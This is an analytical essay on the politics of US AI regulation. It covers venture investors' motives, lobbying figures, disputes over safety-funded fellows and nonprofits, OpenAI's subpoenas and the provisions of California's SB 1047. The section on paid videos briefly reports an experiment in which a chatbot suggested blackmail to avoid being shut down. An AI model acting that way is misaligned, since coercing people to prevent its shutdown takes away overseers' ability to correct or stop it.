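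The proposed 25 percent tax would have applied to people worth more than $100 million and covered their unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of things they own but have not sold. On Andreessen's reading, if a funding round added $80 million to the paper value of a founder's shares, the founder would owe $20 million in cash, with no easy way to raise it except by selling part of the company. He thought the tax would stop people from founding startups and put an end to venture capital firms like his.

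On cryptocurrency, the founders accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush a legal industry through lawsuits. They were also angry that Biden had vetoed a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto assets. Hetzner notes that they omitted the reasons for the extra scrutiny, which included Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank after a run that venture capitalists had helped start.

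Their AI complaint was about Biden's order, which Andreessen said would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies able to run the largest computers. That was an overstatement, since the order mainly required those companies to file reports. Of the three reasons, only this complaint has anything to do with AI safety advocacy. The tax and the crypto lawsuits would have threatened the firm's business just as much if no one had worried about AI.

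Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* suggests a less principled motive, concluding that the founders mostly wanted access and power. In the same podcast, they said they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but that neither Biden nor Gary Gensler, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, would see them. Wanting access is hard to separate from the other motives, because people who want a policy changed naturally want to meet whoever can change it. Gensler's agency, though, dealt with cryptocurrency and had little to do with AI.

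### What officials said in the White House meetings

Andreessen emphasized the AI complaint much more after the election. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, quoted at length in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he described a series of White House meetings that spring as the most alarming he had ever attended. He said officials told him that the government would completely control two or three large AI companies, that nobody should bother founding others, and that the matter was already settled. When Rogan asked what someone does after such a meeting, Andreessen answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

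He repeated the story in December to Bari Weiss of The Free Press. In this version, the officials had told him and his colleagues outright not to fund AI startups. TechCrunch (2024) noted that no one knew whom he had met or how the others in the room would remember the meeting.

Two people who might have known disagreed with Andreessen. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. Sullivan recalled Andreessen urging him to think about how America would benefit if the world's AI applications ran on American technology, as well as about the dangers. Sullivan considered this a fair point. According to TechCrunch, Altman told Weiss that he had been in a room with officials and other AI companies but had heard no plan to restrict the field to a few firms. He dismissed the idea as a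 conspiracy theory.

Neither reply disproves Andreessen's account. Sullivan was describing one conversation, perhaps not the one that upset Andreessen. Altman was probably at different meetings, and his company would clearly have benefited from the plan he denied hearing about. Andreessen's account also has some indirect support, because Sullivan told Axios that the government would need a "new model of relationship" with AI companies, possibly something more ambitious than regulation. An official who expected only a few companies to be able to afford the largest models, and wanted the government to work closely with them, might have said so in a way that sounded like a threat. This is a guess, but it would mean that everyone involved was being more or less honest.

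The story also changed between tellings. According to Hetzner's report of the July podcast, made about two months after the meetings, Andreessen made a different alarming claim. He said officials had told him they could classify areas of mathematics, as the government had once classified parts of nuclear physics. He was still asking whether the administration was creating the AI cartel out of ignorance or malice, which he would hardly have needed to ask if officials had already told him that two or three companies would get the whole market. *The Little Tech Agenda*, published after the meetings, is also calmer about AI than one would expect from investors who had just heard that AI startups were finished.

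The Biden administration's public record doesn't look much like a finished plan either. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that his team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after they left office. Buchanan had reasons to play down the administration's ambitions, but most of what it asked of AI companies was voluntary.

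Even if Andreessen's account is accurate, the meetings cannot explain why the firm entered politics, since Horowitz had announced the campaign spending the previous December. Nor did the meetings give the founders the idea that big companies wanted to use government against small ones, which they had already argued in *Politics & the Future of Tech* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), posted on 2 April. At most, the meetings helped move the firm toward Trump after it had promised to support either party.

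The story has kept circulating anyway. In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed it in a post that got nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. He added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. That career path isn't evidence of what anybody said in a meeting two years earlier, though people can reasonably dislike it.

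### Who gains from safety rules

The firm's most influential argument has been about regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape rules to suit themselves. Andreessen's 2023 essay explains it using Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers supported because they could profit from a ban. In his version, sincere people who fear AI are the Baptists, and AI companies that would like fewer competitors are the bootleggers, who usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to rein in banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks then grew larger.

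Some compliance costs are about the same for every company, so they burden small companies more. If audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it on them, while a startup with $10 million spends 20 percent. The larger company may benefit even if it never wanted the rule, so the argument does not require a conspiracy. The founders usually alleged one, however, and the evidence for it is mixed. Altman asked Congress to require licenses in 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 the following year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they wanted safety rules to hurt smaller rivals.

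Supporters of the rules reply that startups were mostly exempt. The main reporting duty in Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A leading AI chip in 2023 could do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of that size would have taken about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. A startup that adapted someone else's model to read insurance claims would have been far below the threshold. Legislators have since tried thresholds based on money. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

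This is a good reply to the claim that such rules would overwhelm ordinary startups with paperwork, but some problems remain. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $140 million run will cost $35 million after four, and a fixed threshold will begin to cover companies it was not meant for. Some startups also intend to reach the frontier, including the French developer Mistral, whose December 2023 funding round Andreessen Horowitz led. Startups that build on open-weight models depend on whoever publishes them, so a liability rule that persuaded Meta to keep its weights private would raise those startups' costs even if the rule didn't apply to them.

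The firm's side depended on Meta, so "Little Tech" is a slightly misleading name for it. Techdirt notes that Andreessen has been on Meta's board for years. Meta, one of the world's biggest technology companies, wanted the same thing as the startups on open weights, and its interests conflicted with those of the much younger OpenAI and Anthropic.

Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, makes a more moderate case in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast on a network the firm had recently bought. He wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. He denies that the firm wants no rules, saying that its funds last ten years, so it would lose money if AI products did enough harm to make the market collapse. He also raises a problem with another California bill, SB 813, which would have offered some protection from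 lawsuits to developers who chose to meet its standards. If only the biggest companies could afford to qualify, exempting startups from the standards wouldn't help them, because they would still lack that protection.

The host, Nathan Labenz, shared Perault's dislike of concentrated power but disagreed about leaving AI development unregulated. He worried that a company might use AI to speed up its own research in secret, or run powerful models internally without the precautions it takes before a public release. Some of the harm could be irreversible, and a law against harmful use would come too late to prevent it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how capable people expect these systems to become. Someone who expects little danger before release will see little reason to accept the risk of regulatory capture.

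By 2025 the White House was making the capture argument, mainly against Anthropic. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reported that David Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that hurt startups. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's policy chief said he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading. In this case the advocate's language clearly did draw the attack, although Sacks complained about the state rules in the same post. In August 2026 he derided what Anthropic's chief executive wanted as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it only partly answers the objection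 that regulation hurts startups, because an industry can thrive with few competitors, as passenger aviation does under close regulation with two companies making most of the large jets.

### Counting the lobbyists

Many other organizations began lobbying on AI at the same time. Federal law requires organizations that lobby Washington to file quarterly reports on the issues they raised. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics, found that the number of organizations whose reports mentioned AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024.

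These figures measure interest in AI policy, not opposition to safety rules. They count each organization once, whether it raised AI in a single meeting or hired a dozen lobbyists to work only on AI. They also include supporters of regulation and companies that only want a government contract. The reports give one spending total for all of an organization's lobbying, so they don't show how much went to AI.

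The annual totals can't show whether the advocacy or the market caused the jump in 2023, because the pause letter came so soon after ChatGPT. The names of the new lobbying organizations are better evidence. CNBC's *AI lobbying spikes 185% as calls for regulation surge* (2024) found more than 330 organizations that had not lobbied on AI the year before, including Spotify, DoorDash and Tesla as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. DoorDash uses AI and has opinions about privacy, labor and liability, but it has no reason to fear a pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Most of the rise probably came from companies like this, which would have started lobbying once AI became important to their business. The safety campaign may have led some of them to start sooner by making Congress look likely to act.

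The organized opposition was a much smaller group within these totals. By the spring of 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI to lawmakers as a business opportunity and warned that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. Some lawmakers were changing their minds. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, had talked with IBM and its allies for months, and he told Politico that his colleagues had become more realistic about killer robots. Ted Lieu, his Democratic co-chair, had said in 2023 that advanced AI left him "freaked out". A year later he was still open to such fears, but said he could not write a law without knowing exactly what harm it was supposed to prevent.

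## Attacks on safety-funded advisers and nonprofits

AI safety donors were already paying for advisers in some of the most important congressional offices when IBM and Meta began telling lawmakers to worry less about advanced AI. Opponents of safety rules have used this funding against the donors ever since, though its first critics wanted Congress to regulate AI companies more strictly.

### Fellows in Congress

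The main donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism (EA) and now called Coefficient Giving. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had moved straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for companies that build advanced AI.

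Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that Congress turns to for technical advice. Two grants worth $97 million supplied nearly all the funding of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, became a trustee of Anthropic that September. A RAND researcher wrote a licensing proposal, shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked members of another policy network to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said the draft wasn't final.

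The critics Politico quoted thought this network would distort the law. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared Congress would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the network's influence "kind of hidden". Their complaint resembled the earliest criticism of the pause letter, which also came from people who wanted tougher rules on present harms.

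Critics had good reason to ask about conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy officer held one of the company's four board seats. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, that the OpenAI grant bought no shares, and that its officer had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional fellows, and a 1970 law permits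 it. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's current money came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it also promised "ideological diversity". Horizon's web page about the program no longer carried that language.

Politico showed that one donor had paid for a great deal of Washington's AI expertise, but it did not identify any provision that a fellow had written to please that donor. The evidence for a commercial plot was even weaker. Critics said licensing would enrich Anthropic, but its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

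The charge became harsher as others repeated it. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" was an overstatement, since Horizon listed many of the placements on its own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected more carefully that paying through Horizon could mask where the fellows came from, and he wanted full disclosure. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a critic called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided". That was a fair description of AI fellowships but not of lobbying, where hundreds of companies and trade groups were already active.

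### Letters from Congress

In December 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI safety institute under Biden's executive order. Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it planned to fund safety research at two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that the members grew more worried when NIST did not mention the plan at a public session or a later briefing. In a footnote to the letter, they criticized a RAND report on AI and biological weapons for lacking academic peer review.

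This was ordinary oversight. A legislator could object to grants awarded without competition whatever their subject, and the signers came from both parties. The committee also had a Horizon fellow on its staff that autumn, yet its leaders questioned research by another Open Philanthropy grantee.

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went much further in a letter to the attorney general (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). On 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory, he asked about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI safety institute. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose their payments. Cruz argued that the centre should have done so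 because its staff had lobbied policymakers, commented on federal plans and spoken at a Senate forum.

A foreign organization can be a foreign principal under that law, so it was reasonable to ask about registration. But Cruz offered no evidence that the British government had directed or paid for the centre's lobbying. The centre denied wrongdoing, according to Digital Watch's *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy*.

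Cruz wrote in the letter that AI safety meant disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, and that its supporters wanted to control what Americans could say. He accused the centre of focusing on "left-wing social policy" because it mentioned unemployment and inequality. He did not mention human extinction, EA or Open Philanthropy. He could easily have found an EA connection, because Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* had listed the centre that summer among the groups that drew on EA for staff and money. Cruz was continuing an older dispute over online speech and European regulation, and he would probably have made much the same complaint about a British institute that never discussed catastrophe.

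By July 2026 House Republicans were making the accusation against different people. In a letter, six members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that opposed data centers and other AI infrastructure (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They named Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, and a network of socialist nonprofits, but none of the AI safety movement's main donors.

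### Anthropic and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025, David Sacks directed the charge at a company, responding to Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. The two sides had already been arguing about legislation for months. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that the White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic had called it "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a California bill, SB 53.

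Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company would prefer a single federal standard. This is a strong answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush startups. A company that already publishes its safety plans could still gain an advantage when its rivals must publish theirs. But the rivals that SB 53 covers include Google and Meta, which can easily afford the paperwork, so the law would be a poor way to get rid of them.

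Anthropic was also a convenient political target. Axios notes that Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president and stayed away from White House technology events. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the same extinction statement, was on better terms with the administration.

In November, Sacks again criticized the donors, arguing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion persuading Americans to distrust AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their funding to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest funder. It replied that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks because it also wanted people to enjoy the technology's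 benefits.

The map is good evidence that a few people paid for much of the field, but it does not show that they ran a propaganda campaign. The $1 billion is for efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research. Bankman-Fried's company had collapsed three years earlier. Weiss-Blatt calls the result a top-down movement, but Roytburg observes that the groups on her map may use similar language without coordinating.

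Sacks argued that the money had changed public opinion, citing a survey in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This gap could have many causes. If the donors had created it, Americans would be expected to worry mainly about extinction. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. For about a decade, the donors had mostly paid for efforts to persuade elite institutions and had done little to reach anyone else.

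Fear of extinction is still widespread. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, September 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. People can believe this and still worry more about their jobs. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also issued loud warnings of their own before the poll, so it can't show how much the donors contributed to this fear.

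### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI pursued its suspicions about hidden funding through the courts. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop its conversion into a for-profit business, and several nonprofits also opposed the conversion. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company.

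One subpoena went to Encode, a group with three employees that had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered another to him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi, who strongly sides with the nonprofits, reproduces all nine requests. Most concern Musk or companies connected with him, and some also name Meta or the Future of Life Institute. But the fifth covers all of Encode's funding sources, and the seventh covers every document about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, whether or not Musk was involved.

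Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were secretly working with Encode, which had not fully disclosed its funding. He called it strange for a safety group to side with Musk. He said that subpoenas are routine when an outside group enters a lawsuit, that lawyers ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the process server had called Calvin first. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to match the bill to other standards. Calvin disputed this, saying OpenAI had asked California's governor to waive the bill's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government, which would have gutted the bill.

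Broad requests are common, so the wording alone does not prove an attempt to intimidate anyone. Kwon's own explanation is more damaging, because he wrote that OpenAI had long been asking who funded Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53". The company was therefore also interested in the people lobbying for the bill. Kwon produced no evidence that Musk or Meta had paid for any of that work, and Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it.

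Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, had filed nothing in Musk's case. OpenAI subpoenaed all his documents about its restructuring, which he said would have amounted to a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees he had talked to. He said he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him. Kwon replied that the Midas Project was newly formed and had campaigned on Musk's side of the restructuring dispute, and that the subpoena it received did not mention SB 53.

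Answering such demands is expensive for a small organization. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin told The Verge had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. In August 2025 a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI must wait for further material on Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy it and on Meta's role, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The subpoena to Encode also covered that subject.

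OpenAI was mainly defending its corporate restructuring, not responding to warnings about extinction. One of the seven recipients was the San Francisco Foundation, a local philanthropy rather than an AI safety group, which objected that OpenAI had built up its assets for charitable purposes.

### Paying for videos

By 2026 safety groups were spending money to reach the public directly, which made Sacks's theory more plausible than when he proposed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online video makers to devote 60 percent of their work during the program to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had drawn only about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6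 million.

The payments did not always buy agreement. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said afterward that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. But exaggeration attracts viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and then it drew 10 million views. Policy writer Anton Leicht had warned advocates about support that looks manufactured, and a paid campaign with titles like that is easy to portray that way.

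AI companies and investors were paying for persuasion on a larger scale. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors accused "doomers" of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, and Sacks had started a fund of his own. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed doomers' rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction. That connection makes Lehane's concern understandable, but he was objecting to what advocates say, which donor disclosure rules would not address.

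Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, thought the money from both sides had polarized policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights, much as Raji had feared in 2023.

### Would different funding have helped?

Some of the damage was avoidable. Horizon could have published its budget, and RAND's researcher could have posted his draft. Encode could have named all its donors, which would have removed one of Kwon's stated reasons for the subpoena. Advocates could have avoided ties to businesses that stood to gain from their proposals. According to Ball, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under SB 1047, a bill his group was sponsoring. After Pirate Wires reported this, he announced that he would divest. This was a real conflict of interest, and more donors would not have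 prevented it.

Spreading the funding more widely would have been difficult in 2022, when few other philanthropists cared about advanced AI and Congress employed few people who understood it. Zwetsloot himself said government offices should ideally have permanent experts and not need his fellows. More donors would have weakened Weiss-Blatt's argument and might have reassured critics like Raji, who found the network too uniform in its beliefs. But those critics mostly wanted stronger regulation, while Cruz and Sacks objected to the regulation itself and found ways to attack it that didn't depend on who had paid for the fellows.

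By April 2026, the AI safety movement had more varied allies. The Future of Life Institute had gathered Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labor unions and a conservative think tank in support of a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI. That September, after Altman, Amodei and others called for slower development, the Defense Department responded with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Sacks again blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

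## California's SB 1047: the bill, the campaign against it and the veto

California's SB 1047 would have turned the warnings of 2023 into legal duties with penalties. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024 and said it drew heavily on Biden's executive order. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, was a co-sponsor. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

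### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as sent to Newsom, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. No publicly described model was yet that large. Before training one, developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. They would also have had to publish the plan with trade secrets removed, test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and tell the attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

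These duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million of damage. It also covered losses on that scale from crimes a model carried out with little human supervision, and other similarly serious harms. A developer was not responsible if its model only repeated information an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The legislature's findings mention weapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

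The bill held developers to "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, so a catastrophe did not by itself make the developer liable. A court would consider how good the safety plan was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar companies. The attorney general could seek a penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the maximums were $20 million and $60 million, plus damages. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to stop what it was doing.

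The version Wiener had introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was much stricter. It had no dollar threshold and covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so it would have applied to smaller and cheaper models as training methods improved. A developer could avoid most of the duties only by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified the model to bring one out. Without that certification, the developer could not start training a model if an unreasonable risk remained. This restriction on training was the closest the bill came to the pause letter, and the final text omits it, restricting only use and release.

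The bill's first version would also have created a Frontier Model Division to issue standards and review companies' certifications, and it would have required companies to follow safety practices that experts "in academia or the nonprofit sector" generally recognized. Safety donors funded many of those experts, so anyone already worried about the donors' influence could have objected to that clause. Wiener removed the clause in April. The final version required companies only to consider official guidance and industry practice, and it replaced the division with a nine-member board that included one seat for the open-source community.

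The California Legislature amended the wording of the main duty from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "reasonable assurance", and in August this became "reasonable care". The changes Wiener announced on August 15 also dropped the perjury clause and limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger. They were largely concessions to the industry, and Anthropic had asked for several of them.

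The dollar threshold, another later addition, would eventually have excluded training runs of 10²⁶ operations, as cheaper computing brought their cost below $100 million. Neither side discussed this much. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for operations, but the $100 million minimum would have risen with inflation. The final bill was therefore unlikely to spread gradually to startups, but it might have missed dangerous models as they became cheaper to train.

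### What a startup would have owed

Suppose a large company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes its weights. A startup downloads the model and spends $1 million on computing to fine-tune it (train it further on new data) so that it can read medical records.

Under the first text, the startup's version would have been a "derivative model". Only developers of non-derivative models had to assess the model's safety before training, write a safety plan and certify compliance, so the startup owed none of these duties. But the text left unclear whether the startup owed some lesser duties. Developers of covered models had to report safety incidents, review their safeguards periodically and publish a price list. A "developer" was anyone who created, owned or was responsible for a model, and a modified copy of a covered model might itself have counted as covered. The startup could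 have argued that it was an "application developer using sourced models", but the text exempted such developers without defining the term, so a careful founder would have paid for legal advice.

Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model became a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. At 2024 prices of roughly $140 million for 10²⁶ operations, 3 × 10²⁵ would have cost about $42 million. The startup spent $1 million, so it had no duties under the bill. It would still have had to take ordinary care not to injure people, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis noted that California law already required this of everyone. If the startup had spent $50 million, it would have needed its own safety plan and audits, and would have had to meet the bill's other requirements for developers. The first text was more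 lenient with a company spending that much, because it treated every modified copy as derivative, however much the modification cost.

In 2024 the startup would have had no covered model to modify. Training Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by Meta's figure, a little over a third of the threshold.

The bill was a greater and more direct concern for Meta, which published the weights. Its duty of care extended to risks from modified versions, and it could not use a license to pass liability to the startup because the bill made such terms void. Meta might therefore have decided not to publish its next model, and the bill mattered to the startup mostly because of that possibility.

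The shutdown requirement changed in a similar way. In the first text, "full shutdown" meant stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Open-source developers read this as a demand for a kill switch that would work on other people's machines, which no publisher of weights can provide. "A person" could also be read more favorably to mean the developer, but the text didn't say so. The critics were right to ask for narrower wording, and the final version covers only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

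### Would founders have gone to jail?

In June 2024 the startup accelerator Y Combinator circulated a letter warning that AI developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. More than 100 founders signed it. Wiener replied in an open letter on 1 July that the claim about jail was false.

The claim had some basis in the bill's text. The first version required a developer that declared its model safe to explain why in a certification "under penalty of perjury", and by April the annual compliance certificate carried the same penalty. According to the legislature's summary, the bill expanded the scope of the crime of perjury, which is a felony in California punishable by up to four years in prison.

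A person commits perjury only by stating as true something they know to be false. An executive who tested a model carefully, signed the form and later turned out to be wrong would not have committed it. Under the California Legislature's April amendment, a developer who made a "good faith error" about the exemption also counted as complying with that part of the law if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements. Only developers of covered models had to sign anything, which left out nearly all the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter.

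Warnings about jail were accurate only in that, until August, the head of a very large AI project could face prosecution for lying to the state about its dangers. Under the final text, a senior officer signs a statement of compliance, but the text doesn't mention perjury and sets only civil penalties, so anyone still warning about jail in September was wrong.

### The opposition, in order of appearance

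Some of the first objections came from open-source researchers. Jeremy Howard, who founded the small research company Answer.AI, argued in the spring that a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer cannot certify what people will do with it. He wanted the law to regulate uses. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in AI startups, made a similar argument and proposed narrower rules, such as rules against deepfake pornography. Faculty members at the University of California and Caltech also wrote open letters. Most of these academic opponents had no investment to protect, but their research depended on other people's open models. They are the best evidence that sincere belief played a part, because they would probably have opposed the bill even if no investor had.

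Starting in the spring, the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations also opposed the bill, as they do most bills that would put new duties on their members.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator publicly joined the campaign against the bill in June. Andreessen Horowitz devoted a podcast to the bill, complained that its thresholds were arbitrary and shifting and would burden startups, and hired Jason Kinney, a Sacramento lobbyist close to Newsom. The firm had an interest as an investor in AI companies, including some that hoped to train very large models. Y Combinator's interest was in its hundreds of young companies, almost all far too small for the bill to cover. Its strongest argument was therefore the indirect one about open models, but it gave more prominence in its letter to the risk of jail.

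Meta and Google wrote to Wiener late that month. Meta argued that liability for what other people did with a published model would discourage open releases, which many small businesses relied on. Open releases were also Meta's own business strategy. Google kept its best models on its own servers, so it had less to lose from the bill's treatment of open weights. It objected more to the burden on developers, and was itself one of the largest.

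On 6 August Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the modern AI boom, published an essay in Fortune. She called the bill well intended but argued that it would punish developers, weaken open source and deprive academic research of resources. Li had just founded a startup, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. She had also been asking governments to fund academic AI research for years, so the investment doesn't make her insincere. But no university was likely to spend $100 million training a model, so her warning about academic research also depended on companies keeping their models private.

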